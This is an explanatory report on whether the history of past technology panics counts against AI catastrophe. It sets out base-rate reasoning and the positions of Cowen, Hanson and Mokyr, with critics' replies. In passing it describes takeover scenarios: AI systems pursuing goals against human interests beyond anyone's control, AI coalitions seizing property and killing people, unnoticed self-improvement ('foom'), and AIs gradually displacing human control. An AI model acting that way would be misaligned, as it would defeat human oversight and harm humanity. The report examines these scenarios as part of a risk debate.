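# Past technology panics as an argument against AI catastrophe: economists' base rates and the replies

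## What is the argument from past technology fears?

The argument from past technology fears is that artificial intelligence (AI) will probably not cause a catastrophe, because people have feared new machines for centuries and most of the disasters they expected never came. Many economists reason this way. A popular version still appears in *Artificial Intelligence Is Scary* (Schlott, 2026), a commentary for the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank in Washington. The commentary appeals to history as a reminder that technology makes lives better.

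"AI catastrophe", informally "AI doom", means that AI causes human extinction or a permanent loss of human control over the future. People who take the danger seriously mostly describe two routes to it. Either someone uses AI to do enormous damage, for instance by designing a pathogen, or AI systems come to pursue goals that conflict with human interests and grow too capable for anyone to stop. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) found that writers on both sides often use "extreme", "catastrophic" and "existential" interchangeably and sometimes apply them to much milder harms. Such loose usage weakens an argument from history, because the past offers plenty of evidence about how machines affect jobs but very little about whether they could cause extinction.

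### Base rates and the outside view

The argument borrows its logic and terms from forecasting. Suppose a couple want to add a room to their house. Their builder estimates the time for each stage, from foundations to wiring, and arrives at a total of four months. This is an inside view, a forecast from the causal details of the case itself. The couple then ask ten neighbours who added similar rooms and learn that eight of the ten jobs took more than six months. This gives them an outside view, a forecast from the record of similar cases. The ten jobs are their reference class, the set of past cases with which they group the new one. The base rate is how often the outcome occurred in that set, here eight in ten. If the couple therefore start out 80 percent confident that their own job will take more than six months, that figure is their prior, the probability they give to a claim before they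 weigh the evidence specific to it. They may still revise it if, for example, their builder has already laid the foundations.

Planners who rely on the inside view tend to underestimate costs. Flyvbjerg (2021), in *Top-Ten Behavioral Biases in Project Management*, compared planned with actual costs across eight types of construction. On average, the 243 dams in the sample cost 96 percent more than planned. Buildings cost 36 percent more, though the sample included only 24 of them.

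The best-known story about the method concerns a team writing a school curriculum in Israel. One member was the psychologist Daniel Kahneman, who developed the contrast between the two views with Amos Tversky. As Flyvbjerg retells it in *From Nobel Prize to Project Management* (2006), the members guessed that they would need 18 to 30 months. Someone then asked the team's curriculum expert how comparable teams had fared. The expert recalled that about 40 percent had given up and that none of the rest had finished in under seven years. The expert had already known this when making the first guess but had not used it. Kahneman's team finished eight years later.

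Economists who cite past technology fears suspect that people who worry about AI have become absorbed in the details of a scenario and forgotten how such scenarios usually turn out. Flyvbjerg calls the underlying habit "uniqueness bias", the tendency to see one's own project as more singular than it is. But he also grants that a truly unique project has no similar cases, which makes the outside view impossible. In his earlier paper, he admits that a forecast built on precedent can miss outcomes that lie outside all precedent, and he thought a good reference class was harder to find for new and unfamiliar technologies. Both cautions apply especially strongly to AI catastrophe.

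### The argument in steps

Swoboda and colleagues rewrote three other sceptical arguments about AI as numbered premises, which makes it easier to see what a critic has to deny. The same treatment of the argument from history gives roughly this:

1. People have often warned that a new technology would bring disaster, and nearly all of those warnings proved false or greatly exaggerated.
2. Labour-saving machines have not caused lasting mass unemployment, although people have repeatedly expected them to.
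3. General-purpose technologies such as steam power and electricity spread slowly enough for societies to adapt, and did more good than harm.
4. AI is a technology of the same kind, and the warnings about it are of the same kind.
5. A forecaster should start from how often an outcome occurred in the class to which the new case belongs.

*Weak conclusion:* warnings of AI catastrophe start from a low prior and need strong evidence.

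6. The evidence specific to AI is not strong enough to overcome that low prior.

*Strong conclusion:* AI catastrophe is very unlikely.

People who use the argument often treat the three historical premises as one, but each rests on different evidence and has different implications for AI catastrophe.

A technology panic is a widespread fear of a new technology that later looks much exaggerated. If most past fears of disaster were panics, the fear of AI may be one too. Mueller (2026) offers a current version of this argument in *Artificial Intelligence and the persistent survival of cosmic alarmism*. His examples include the belief after the First World War that the next war would wipe out European civilization, and the political scientist Hans Morgenthau's judgement in 1979 that the world was moving toward nuclear war. These forecasts are mainly about war and only secondarily about technology.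 They also show why false alarms are hard to count. A false alarm is a warning of harm that did not come true, but some harms are avoided because people heed the warning. Fear of nuclear war, for example, may have helped prevent it. A list of failed warnings also leaves out missed harms, which arrived without adequate warning.

The claim about work has a longer history in economics. Most economists reject the belief that labour-saving machines cause lasting mass unemployment, and call it the Luddite fallacy, after the English textile workers who broke machines in the 1810s. A common example, repeated in Futurism's *Cloudy Forecast*, is that cash machines did not eliminate bank tellers. But David Ricardo, one of the founders of economics, added a chapter to his *Principles* arguing that machinery could be "very injurious" to workers, as Basharzad recalls in *We Need to Do Nothing About AI*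 (2026), an essay for the free-market Foundation for Economic Education. Still, Ricardo feared for labourers' livelihoods, and nobody thought the power loom would cause human extinction. It would take a further argument to show that humanity will survive AI because employment survived earlier machines.

With general-purpose technologies, the issue is largely speed. These are technologies that people use across most of the economy, that keep improving and that lead to further inventions. Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, argued in Quillette's *What Are Reasonable AI Fears?* (2023) that even the Industrial Revolution was fast without being "lumpy", meaning that single inventions rarely changed everything at once. If AI follows that pattern, people will encounter its failures while they are still small and will have time to correct them. Many forecasters expect moderate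 economic effects. In *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, a recent survey, the median economist and the median employee of an AI company both expected substantial advances in AI by 2030 but annual growth of only 2.5 percent. Anton Korinek, an economist at the University of Virginia on leave at the AI company Anthropic, disputes the comparison with past technologies. In Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *We Must Act Now* (2026), which announced a statement by economists about AI's economic effects, Korinek said that steam, electricity and computers each gave societies decades to adapt, whereas AI may give them only a few years.

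The argument depends most on premise 4, because without it the history of other technologies isn't evidence about AI. A commenter on the web forum LessWrong recognized this while defending the strong conclusion in the discussion under *I don't get it, seriously I do not understand*. The commenter wrote that, over hundreds or thousands of technologies, nearly all predictions of harm had turned out exaggerated or false, so alarm about AI should fail as well "with really high probability". But the commenter also identified the crux as how special AI is compared with other technologies. Critics answer that an AI agent pursues a goal over many steps and chooses its own actions, while a tool does only what its user does with it. The two sides therefore also dispute which past cases make a fair comparison.

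### A weak conclusion and a strong one

A little arithmetic shows how far apart the two conclusions are. By Bayes' rule, the standard rule for revising a probability,

odds after the evidence = odds before the evidence × strength of the evidence,

where the strength is how many times likelier the evidence would be if the warning were true than if it were false. Suppose, purely for illustration, that one grave warning in a thousand comes true. The prior odds are then 1 to 999. Evidence a hundred times likelier under a true warning than under a false one raises them to 100 to 999, a probability of about 9 percent. Evidence only twice as likely leaves the probability at about 0.2 percent.

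Someone could therefore accept every historical premise and still arrive at a one-in-eleven chance of catastrophe. The record of past technologies bears on the first number in the sum, but it can't settle the second, which depends on what researchers learn about AI systems themselves. The historical premises may therefore support the weak conclusion without supporting the strong one. Premise 6 needs its own defence, and people who argue from history often leave it out.

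Basharzad's essay is an example of the weak conclusion. He argues that extraordinary claims require extraordinary evidence, and that the evidence for an economic upheaval is thin. He is criticizing the economists' statement on jobs and growth, which does not mention extinction. But he also recommends that governments do nothing until there is clear evidence of widespread harm, and a low prior cannot justify that. Homeowners buy fire insurance even though most houses never burn down. How much precaution a small risk deserves depends on the size of the loss and on whether anyone would be left to respond after the first clear evidence appeared.

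Critics of the argument can be hasty too. Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy (2023) survey and reject sceptical arguments in *AI Risk Skepticism*. They quote the claim that AI, like past revolutionary technologies, will not replace human workers, and call it "readily disproven", arguing that technology and job replacement are now moving at an unprecedented pace. Much of the disagreement between the two sides is about whether the pace is unprecedented, so asserting that it is does not refute the claim.

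### Why economists reason this way

Economists' training is part of the explanation. They learn early that the Industrial Revolution, which many people experienced as upheaval and loss, made their descendants many times richer. They also learn to doubt that a new thing needs a new theory. Hanson compares AIs to both labourers and machines, and defends this by pointing out that most economic theory already describes abstract agents who always make the best possible move. An economist with that outlook sees AI as a hard problem to study with familiar tools. Joel Mokyr, a Nobel laureate who studies the history of technology, is less worried about AI than about the social and political institutions around it, according to Chicago Booth Review's *Capitalisn't* (2026).

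Economists also distrust long causal stories that nobody has tested. In Marginal Revolution's *Existential risk, AI, and the inevitable turn in human history* (2023), Tyler Cowen, also of George Mason University, complained about nine-part arguments resting on eight new concepts. He added that destruction is always easier to describe than the many ways a society might hold together. His complaint has a reasonable statistical basis, since nine independent steps that are each 80 percent likely will all hold only about 13 percent of the time. However, the steps in a real argument are seldom independent, and a conclusion may have more than one route to it. Cowen has since challenged people who worry about AI to make predictions that one could invest on. Yglesias (2026), in *The economy could survive a downtick in A.I*, replied that they have done so, and that their advice has mostly been to buy.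 Someone who expects AI to become enormously powerful will expect AI shares to rise, whether the chance of extinction is 5 percent or 85 percent, so a market test is little help in judging the part of the story Cowen doubts.

Economists who remember past forecasts of doom that failed are also somewhat weary of new ones. In 1968 the biologist Paul Ehrlich predicted that hundreds of millions of people would starve in the 1970s. In 1980 the economist Julian Simon bet Ehrlich and two colleagues that five metals of their choosing would not become scarcer over the decade, and by 1990 all five were cheaper after inflation. American commentators in the early 1960s warned that automation would leave millions permanently without work, but by 1966 US unemployment was below 4 percent.

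The habits that protect economists from such forecasts may also lead them to overlook the risk of human extinction. Remarks on the subject that the Australian Treasury (2026) published in May attribute this neglect to the discipline's tools, which suit marginal changes and risks that can be priced. Economists are less comfortable with improbable events of enormous scale, especially when the probabilities are themselves uncertain.

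### Spring 2023

Economists were drawn into the debate within a few weeks. OpenAI had released the chatbot ChatGPT in November 2022, followed in March 2023 by GPT-4, a much stronger model. On 22 March the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit organisation concerned with large-scale risks, published an open letter, *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), which eventually gathered more than 31,000 signatures. The signers asked all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. In a single paragraph they asked whether people should automate away all the jobs, a question in the economists' field, and whether they should risk losing control of civilization. The signers also cited their own precedents, writing that society had paused other dangerous technologies, including human cloning and changes to the human germline.

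A week later, on 29 March, Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI researcher and one of the first to warn of extinction, went much further in *Time* magazine. In a passage quoted in Skeptic magazine, he wrote that the most likely result of building a superhumanly smart AI under anything like current conditions was that everyone on Earth would die. Cowen published his post on the printing press and the unpredictability of radical change that month. On 14 April, Hanson published his essay replying to both the letter and Yudkowsky.

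Economists have disagreed since. By mid-July 2026 the economists' statement had close to 2,000 signatories, according to Axios' *Top economists issue warning on AI's implications* (2026), and Cowen was among them. The statement concerns economic upheaval, so signing it did not mean he had retreated from his position on extinction. John Cochrane of Stanford's Hoover Institution refused to sign, and answered that he was glad no policymaker had tried to "steer" the development of the steam engine.

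## How do economists use history against AI doom?

Economists who doubt AI doom tend to cite the same few inventions, above all the printing press, the steam engine and the personal computer, but they draw different conclusions from them. Some conclude that warnings about new technology usually prove wrong, and some that technology has done more good than harm on balance. Others conclude that nobody can forecast what a new technology will do, or that change comes gradually enough for people to correct their mistakes. Tyler Cowen, Robin Hanson and Joel Mokyr have made the best-known versions of these arguments. Each relies mainly on one of the conclusions but also uses the others, and some of the combinations are inconsistent.

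### Nobody foresaw the printing press

In a March 2023 post for Marginal Revolution, Cowen writes that most Americans have spent their lives in a bubble "outside of history", with their country dominant abroad and no radical technological change at home. He expected AI to end that, and he looked to the printing press for an idea of what would follow. Printing helped bring about the scientific and industrial revolutions. It also spread the writings of Lenin, Hitler and Mao. Cowen is willing to count the wars of religion among its harms too, but he would still take the press "in a heartbeat".

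Cowen's main point is that people at the start of printing had no real idea what it would change, and neither did people at the start of the fossil-fuel era. He concludes that the right attitude to AI is "radical agnosticism", by which he means treating every specific scenario as unlikely. He calls extinction "a distant possibility", like every other imagined future. He also declines to argue with people like Yudkowsky on their own terms, because he thinks long arguments about the far future give people the illusion that they can predict it.

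The history supports part of Cowen's argument. Nobody in the 1450s could have predicted that movable type would contribute to the wars of the seventeenth century, and AI's social consequences may be just as hard to foresee. But Cowen allows that people can predict the short term, if imperfectly, and some of the alarm is about the fairly short term. Noah Smith, an economist who wants sceptics to be more frightened, quotes one such estimate in *Two missing pieces in the AI safety discussion* (2026). Evan Hubinger, a researcher at Anthropic, puts the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade above 10 percent. Hubinger may be wrong, but the slow, indirect effects of printing are weak evidence either way, since an engineer can predict that a particular reactor design will melt down without knowing how nuclear power will change civilization.

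Cowen's other example, fire, is weaker. He jokingly imagines a prehistoric objector who complains that everything will burn. Nobody knows what people predicted when they first used fire, so the example can't show that their predictions were bad.

### Does ignorance mean safety?

Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist and blogger, gave the best-known reply in *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy*, a post on his blog Astral Codex Ten ("MR" is Cowen's blog). Alexander defines the fallacy as concluding that things will be fine because it is completely uncertain what will happen. He could not work out what the strong version of Cowen's argument was, so he tried three possible versions.

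Perhaps Cowen means that almost nothing kills humanity, so a warning needs strong evidence, which nobody has in a state of ignorance. Alexander answers with a thought experiment in which astronomers spot an alien starship a hundred miles long heading for Earth. Nobody knows what will happen, but it would be strange to conclude that the ship is not worth worrying about. There are no earlier starships from which to calculate a base rate, and Alexander thinks there are no earlier cases for AI more capable than humans either. One can count past inventions instead, but that requires an argument that inventions are the right comparison, which Cowen does not give.

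Or perhaps he means that extinction is only one of many possible outcomes. The aliens might want to buy uranium, make converts, or settle on Venus. With a hundred outcomes on the list, extinction seems to have a 1 percent chance, and doubling the list would halve that. But the outcomes are not equally likely or equally specific, so counting them doesn't give the probability of extinction. Cowen's remark that every specific scenario is unlikely has the same weakness, because AI could cause extinction in many ways. If there were a hundred mutually exclusive ways, each with a probability of 0.3 percent, every one would be unlikely, but the total would be 30 percent.

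The remaining possibility is a rule that treats the risk from an unproven danger as zero. Alexander recalls that early in the coronavirus pandemic, doctors found no studies on whether the virus spread between people. They reassured the public that there was no evidence that it did, although they also had no evidence that it didn't.

Alexander is right that ignorance doesn't imply safety, but he goes too far in saying that total uncertainty about a statement calls for a probability of 50 percent. That figure comes from dividing the possibilities into two, true and false. Dividing them into a hundred gives 1 percent, by the same method that Alexander has just rejected. Ignorance doesn't justify either number. At the time, he put the chance of extinction at 33 percent after long thought about AI, and that estimate needs its own defence.

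### If standing still is impossible

Cowen's argument about how to act is better than any of these three. He anticipates the question of whether anyone would board a plane with no idea whether it could land, and replies that nobody can stay on the ground. In his view, American dominance was already under strain, radical technological change was coming, and the old stability would end whatever anyone decided about AI. The choice is then between two uncertain futures, and the one with AI at least has visible benefits, including cheaper intelligence, help against other existential risks and a longer American lead over China. On this reading, he doesn't need to show that AI is safe, only that declining it would be no safer.

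This also helps explain Cowen's support for alignment work, which Alexander's summary leaves out. Alignment is the effort to make AI systems pursue the goals that people intend, and Cowen has funded some of it through his grant programme, Emergent Ventures. He would have little reason to do so if he inferred from uncertainty that all would be well.

Mokyr has taken a similar position on progress in general. In *Economic Progress and its Discontents* (2023), a lecture that does not mention AI, he called the risks of technological stasis "far more troubling" than those of progress. His reason was that burning fossil fuels has created a danger he doubts governments can agree to end, so people need new energy technology to undo the damage.

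Mokyr and Cowen argue persuasively that a society can't freeze itself, but it doesn't follow that it must adopt any particular technology at full speed. Mokyr's lecture mentions the Montreal Protocol of 1987, in which governments agreed to ban and replace the chemicals that were damaging the ozone layer. That was easier than restraining AI would be, since the harm was known and substitutes were available, but progress continued without those chemicals. For Our Posterity's *Response to Tyler Cowen on AI risk* accepts that humanity is going ahead with AI and asks how to make that go well, starting with reliable control over the systems, and Cowen's argument gives no reason to refuse that question.

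Cowen's defence also assumes that a future with AI is not much likelier to end in extinction than one without it, which is a judgement about the very scenarios he says nobody can assess. He could reply that when people are equally ignorant about both futures, the visible benefits should decide. But it is not obvious that they are equally ignorant, because humanity's long record of survival comes entirely from a world without superhuman AI.

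### Gradual and lawful change

Hanson's April 2023 essay in Quillette uses history to make a fairly detailed forecast of AI. He argues that innovation has mostly been incremental, and that most change for at least a century has been lawful and peaceful. He therefore expects AI to develop under "lawful capitalism", with many organisations supplying many competing systems. In his view, these organisations will test their AIs because they are liable for damage, and customers will prefer AIs that behave well. If an AI turns out to have the wrong goals, its makers and users will suffer most of the harm, so they have a strong reason to look for such faults early. The worst failures would resemble a military coup, or managers stealing from a firm's owners, and these seldom threaten the rest of the world. Hanson would extend liability law, and perhaps require insurance, where outsiders might suffer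 more than the makers.

He discusses the fears in order, from the most reasonable to the least. He doesn't consider a sudden loss of most jobs the most likely scenario, but he thinks it is likely enough to plan for, since most humans might starve if charity fell short. He proposes insurance that pays out from a global portfolio of assets if robots take most jobs. He also grants that a coalition of AIs and their allies could seize property and kill most people, because human coalitions have done such things before. He argues that the threat of punishment and the fear of becoming the next target usually prevent this among humans more than kindness does, and he expects similar restraints to work on AIs.

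Hanson puts "foom" at the far end of the scale. In this scenario, one AI system finds a way to improve itself vastly faster than before and turns into an agent with new goals, all without its owners noticing. He gives this a probability of much less than one percent. Technologies rarely advance in sudden jumps or improve abilities across the board, and a single project rarely keeps a powerful technology secret for long, so a technology that did all three would be rarer still.

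This is the most explicit form of the outside view, and it is a real argument, not an appeal to ignorance. But multiplying the probabilities of rare events works only if the events are independent. An AI that became much better at AI research might well improve both suddenly and across many abilities for the same reason.

Hanson also attributes the fear to "othering", or treating a group as a threat because it seems different. In an earlier passage, quoted in *Robin Hanson asks why not wait on AI risk*, he likened worries about AI to worries about admitting too many immigrants or giving the young too much freedom to question tradition. In his 2023 essay, he adds that over the last few centuries people have usually done better by trading with their enemies than by trying to control or destroy them. Othering may explain why some people fear AI, but the fear could still be correct, and trade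 has not always protected the weaker side. In *Joel Mokyr on Clans, Corporations, and a Culture of Growth* (2026), an interview by Cowen for Conversations with Tyler, Mokyr recalled that European technology was so far ahead in the First Opium War that one English ship was blowing a mighty empire "to pieces". Britain and China had long been trading partners. The war ended in 1842, before Hanson's century of mostly peaceful change, and a reader may wonder why the count should start after it.

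Hanson's conclusion is also narrower than it first appears, because his history of lawful change is evidence against a violent AI takeover but not against a peaceful one. He accepts that AIs may slowly gather more wealth than humans, until humans are no longer central to running their civilization. Many critics find this unacceptable even if the AIs earned their position fairly. Hanson, who thinks of AIs as humanity's descendants, is much less troubled by it. But if the shift were permanent, it would be an AI catastrophe as this report uses the term, because humans would have lost control of the future.

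### People learn and correct

Mokyr emphasizes that people repaired the damage past technologies caused. He accepts that inventions regularly cause harms nobody foresaw, but "humans learn, adapt, and correct", he writes in *Is Technology Our Enemy?* (2025), a 2023 commentary that a policy institute at Bocconi University reissued when he won the Nobel prize. He says that fixing technology with more technology has worked "more often than not". He allows that things may be different this time, but "perhaps not as much" as people who predict doom suggest. He finds it hard to see how AI could threaten humanity's existence the way thermonuclear bombs do. He worries more that it could destroy trust in institutions and sources of information, and democratic society along with it.

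Fixing problems "more often than not" is too low a standard when the risk is extinction. People took lead out of petrol after some fifty years of harm, which was possible because plenty of people were still alive to act. Mokyr also weakens his own reassurance in his commentary. He admits that experts can at least estimate how likely the various outcomes of climate change are, but can't do the same for AI because they have no scientific models from which to calculate its side effects.

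Mokyr was more definite in October 2025, the week his Nobel Prize was announced. In Marketplace's *Nobel laureate Joel Mokyr on innovation, AI, and humans messing things up* (2025), he rejected the "apocalyptic view" that AI will replace the human race and said he expected none of the pessimistic predictions about AI to come true. But he also said that major technological changes in the past were slow enough for institutions to adjust, and that if change is very quick, institutions will fall behind and societies could be in trouble. He did not say that AI would give institutions enough time to adjust.

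The following month, Aventine's *Newsletter / Issue No. 49* (2025) carried an interview in which Mokyr named the dangers he does consider existential: climate change, government debt and demographic change. He left AI off the list and hoped it would help with those three. When the interviewer asked, in a question about jobs, whether this time was going to be different, Mokyr replied that the answer was "basically: No". He explained that ageing societies will run short of workers, so his answer concerns mass unemployment, though readers could easily misapply it to extinction. His closest answer on extinction is still the "perhaps not as much" of 2023.

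On 7 December 2025, three days before he received the prize, Mokyr told an audience in Stockholm that "lessons of history are almost completely useless". Taken literally, this undermines his own case, which relies on the historical lesson that technological fixes have usually worked. He had made a similar point in Social Science Bites' *Joel Mokyr on Economic Lessons from the Past* (2022), where he said he tells his students that if a sentence starts with "History teaches us", the rest of it is probably wrong.

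The setting partly explains Joel Mokyr's remark. According to IVA's *Lessons of history are almost completely useless!* (2025), a notice from the Swedish engineering academy that hosted him, he was describing how radically life today differs from life in the past. The notice does not mention AI or suggest that he was withdrawing his views on it. He didn't give up historical comparison either. The day before, in Nobel Prize's *Transcript from an interview with Joel Mokyr* (2025), he had compared AI with the printing press, the steam engine and his first personal computer. The day after, in the slides for his Nobel lecture, Mokyr (2025) presented an "empirical regularity" that new instruments have often set off waves of scientific discovery. He had also subtitled a 2018 article "Some Lessons from Economic History", as haskelecon's *Slow productivity growth* (2025) records.

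He probably objects to ready-made lessons, which assume that what happened before will happen again, but approves of using history to find out how things work. His complaint in 2022 was about "facile" lessons. This reading removes most of the conflict, but not all of it. He says people correct a harm by noticing it, understanding its cause and finding a substitute. That is a mechanism, and one can ask whether it would work on AI. But he also says such fixes have worked more often than not, which is a frequency. Applying that frequency to an age he calls radically different is what he warns his students against.

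### Reassuring forecasts are forecasts too

If nobody can foresee what a radical technology will do, optimists can't foresee it either. Someone who promised in 1500 that printing would bring Europe peace, for example, would have been badly wrong. This is a problem for the argument that warnings usually fail, which Jeffrey Miron and Bryan Caplan make more directly than Cowen, Hanson or Mokyr do. Miron lists past alarms, and Caplan treats the failure of earlier doomsayers as a base rate. Their reasoning works only if hearing a warning is a reason to worry less. But if such forecasts are worthless, neither a warning nor a reassurance should change a listener's estimate of the danger.

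The same argument has advocates outside economics, including James Lewis of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, and Marc Andreessen, a venture capitalist who invests in AI companies. In his 2023 essay *Why AI Will Save the World*, Andreessen argues that every technology that matters, from electric lighting to the internet, has set off a moral panic. He concedes that a panic does not prove there is nothing to worry about. He uses history to explain why people fear AI, but his case against extinction rests on a separate claim that AI is computer code that people own and control, with no desires of its own.

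If nobody can foresee AI's effects, that weakens the argument that technology benefits people on balance as much as it weakens predictions of catastrophe. The argument is a judgment about the past, and applying it to AI means predicting that AI's effects will be good. Cowen predicts that "the good will considerably outweigh the bad" in the same post in which he says that nobody can foresee such things. Mokyr told Marketplace that the pessimists would be wrong, and weeks later told Aventine that it would be "rash and irresponsible" to say how AI will change things. He compared it to asking Thomas Newcomen, who built an early steam engine, how his invention would change the world.

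An economist could avoid this difficulty by arguing that, for new technologies, forecasts based on causal detail are worthless but forecasts based on past frequencies still work, much as homeowners can trust their neighbours' experience of building work over a builder's schedule. This position is coherent, and many people who quote Cowen may have it in mind. But it gives up radical agnosticism, because it uses frequencies to forecast, and it brings back Alexander's problem of which cases to count.

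Whether technology looks beneficial also depends on when its effects are judged. Mokyr told Cowen in February 2026 that overall living standards in Britain were probably not much better in 1840 than in 1760. He said the Industrial Revolution was not so obviously good for the people who lived through it, but was very good for their grandchildren. Most economists would accept that trade-off in hindsight, but extinction would leave no grandchildren to benefit.

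The claim that change is gradual is also a forecast, so it fits no better with Cowen's agnosticism. It is more useful than the other three, however, because it bears directly on catastrophe. If change is gradual, failures can be corrected while they are still small. People could also see the claim turn out to be wrong, for instance if one laboratory suddenly pulled far ahead of the rest.

By 2026 Cowen was making such forecasts himself. New Savanna's *AI won't unfold in society as fast as the Silicon Valley pundits* (2026) reproduces the description of a keynote in which he predicted that "human bottlenecks" would limit AI to raising economic growth from about 2 percent to about 2.5 percent. He also expected jobs to change radically without mass unemployment. He could defend this as the kind of short-term prediction he had always allowed. But the forecast has little bearing on extinction,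 since most of the economy could adopt AI slowly while a few laboratories built very dangerous systems.

Cowen has meanwhile become surer that standing still is impossible. According to the summary of his March 2026 Free Press column, "How to Lose the AI Arms Race", America's enemies will not put the brakes on AI development. That summer a friend asked him what could stop AI or significantly slow it down, and he answered, "Not much." He again drew on history. Amazon, eBay and Google continued to grow after the dot-com crash, and builders still built homes after the housing crash, so he expects the foundations of AI to survive even if some of the companies go bankrupt. People who fear a catastrophe could accept all of this, and they would then lose the hope that AI might stall before it became dangerous.

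## What does the record of past alarms show?

People who say that technology alarms nearly always prove false usually support the claim with a handful of examples. In *Will AI Destroy the World?*, the Harvard economist Jeffrey Miron gives a typical set. He begins with prominent warnings about AI, including one from Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel prize for work on the neural networks behind modern AI. Hinton estimates a 10 to 20 percent chance that AI will cause human extinction within thirty years. Miron then lists six earlier predictions and concludes that catastrophic predictions about new technologies overestimate the harm and underestimate people's ability to adapt. He allows that this time could be different but would bet against it.

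### Miron's six examples

Only one of the six, the automation scare of the 1960s, clearly supports him. It was a false alarm, though about jobs rather than survival.

Four of the others were underestimates of a technology, not alarms about one. In 1977 Ken Olsen, co-founder of Digital Equipment Corporation, reportedly saw no reason for anyone to have a computer at home. In 1995 the astronomer Clifford Stoll mocked the idea that people would soon buy books and newspapers over the internet. In 1998 the economist Paul Krugman predicted that the internet's effect on the economy would prove no greater than the fax machine's. In 2007 Steve Ballmer, then head of Microsoft, said the iPhone had "no chance" of gaining a significant market share. If these mistakes hold any lesson for AI, it is that confident, well-informed people often fail to see how much a new technology will do, which should worry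 those who dismiss AI at least as much as those who fear it.

Some of the quotations have also lost their context. Ballmer was talking to USA Today, as MacRumors' *Ballmer on iPhone Marketshare* (2007) noted at the time, not to Fortune, as Miron writes. According to Snopes, Olsen's sentence is misleading on its own because it doesn't show what he meant by a home computer. Krugman has since admitted that his prediction was wrong, and says he made it in a throwaway piece that he can't remember writing. Stoll was wrong about shopping, but Poynter (2015) also quotes his complaint that the internet was an ocean of unedited data without editors, reviewers or critics, and that complaint has held up rather well. These details matter little for AI, but they show that writers compile such lists by copying memorable remarks from one another, and a prediction is much more likely to be memorable if it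 was wrong.

The remaining example is the only one about the end of civilization. In November 1946 the Emergency Committee of Atomic Scientists, led by Albert Einstein, published six statements about atomic energy, which Princeton Alumni Weekly's *Atomic Scientists and Albert Einstein* (1946) printed in full. Miron quotes the committee as warning that nuclear weapons would "surely destroy our civilization", and adds that they have not. But the committee said this would happen if war broke out.

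Read literally, the warning was still wrong, because nobody used atomic bombs in the Korean or Vietnam wars. But the scientists presumably meant a full-scale war between countries that both had the bomb, which has not happened, so their warning has not yet proved true or false. They were right that other nations could work out how to make atomic bombs for themselves and that the bombs would become more destructive. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in 1949, with some help from spies, and the United States tested a hydrogen bomb in 1952.

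James Lewis makes a stronger claim than Miron in CSIS's *AI and Rumors of Impending Doom*, where he calls AI the latest in a series of panics, "all of which have proven to be wrong". One of his examples is a pundit's 2019 forecast of a pandemic that would quickly kill tens of millions. Lewis counts this as a failure because Covid-19 killed 7 million people in three years, but that is the official count. The World Health Organization estimated that about 15 million more people than normal died in the first two years alone. The forecast is a poor example of a false alarm, because it came months before the worst pandemic in a century and overstated the deaths by perhaps a factor of two or three. Lewis also grants one exception, that nuclear weapons did pose a real existential threat, and this matters more to an argument about extinction than the rest of his list.

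### Did anyone expect trains to end the world?

The common belief that people once expected earlier technologies to end the world is mostly false. The venture capitalist Sarah Guo repeated it when she told a panel on AI that everything from trains to electricity "was considered the end of the world at some point".

Trains certainly caused a panic. Victorian doctors speculated in medical journals that the speed and jolting of railway travel injured the brain. They thought many passengers might have a hidden madness that could suddenly make them attack the people next to them. Newspapers reported on railway madmen, and some by-laws required insane passengers to travel in a separate carriage. The doctors were qualified and their theory was not obviously silly at the time, but they were wrong. They feared for individual passengers, however, and there seems to be no record of anyone making a serious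 argument that railways would wipe out humanity.

Fear of electricity was better founded. In 1889 a telegraph worker named John Feeks died in the overhead wires above a New York street after touching a line that should have carried only a low voltage. The city's wiring killed several other people too, and New Yorkers had good reason to demand that the companies bury it. Thomas Edison, who sold direct current, campaigned against his rival George Westinghouse's alternating current as too dangerous. Edison knew as much about electricity as anyone alive and seems to have believed what he said, but he also stood to profit from the fear. Neither he nor the New Yorkers predicted the end of the world, and his narrower forecast was wrong, since households everywhere now use alternating current fairly safely.

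The public was usually more afraid of nuclear power than the experts were. In 1975 the Rasmussen report, an official American study, estimated that an accident of the kind that happened at Three Mile Island in 1979 had a chance of between 1 in 250 and 1 in 25,000 for each year a reactor runs. Larger accidents followed at Chernobyl in 1986 and Fukushima in 2011. Those who warned of serious accidents were therefore right that they could happen, though many people overestimated how often they would happen and how many people they would kill. Here too, no credible forecaster seems to have said that power stations would cause human extinction.

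Sceptics often cite nuclear power as an example of the harm a panic can do, because American utilities stopped ordering reactors. Hansen and Tickner, in *The precautionary principle and false alarms*, attribute the halt more to economics than to fear. By September 1974, well before Three Mile Island, utilities had delayed 57 of 191 planned or unfinished plants, and fourteen months later they had delayed 122. Inflation had made borrowing expensive, and demand for electricity was growing more slowly than expected.

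The case of the Large Hadron Collider, the particle accelerator that the laboratory CERN switched on near Geneva in 2008, comes much closer to what Guo had in mind. That year a man in Hawaii sued to stop it, alleging that it might create a black hole that would swallow the Earth. He was predicting human extinction, and his credentials were a minor in physics and a career in nuclear medicine. CERN replied that specialists in every relevant field had examined the danger and found none. One of their reasons was that cosmic rays have struck the Earth at higher energies for billions of years without making a black hole that destroyed it.

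The collider alarm was a false alarm about extinction, but it resembles the alarm about AI only superficially. An outsider raised it, and the people who understood the machine had good evidence that it was safe. In the case of AI, some of the field's most eminent researchers are giving the warning, and those who disagree with them have no equivalent of the cosmic-ray evidence. Nuclear weapons are the obvious past case of leading experts warning that their own field's invention might destroy civilization, and that warning has not yet been proved right or wrong.

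### Harms that people missed

Mokyr borrows the historian Edward Tenner's term "bite-back" for the unexpected effects of an invention. He thinks these effects are usually bad and occur because many inventions work before anyone understands why. Lead stopped petrol engines from knocking but was highly toxic. Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) worked well in spray cans but damaged the ozone layer. Builders valued asbestos for decades before accepting that it was dangerous. Artificial fertilizer helps feed a large part of humanity, but nitrogen runoff from fields has created dead zones in coastal waters.

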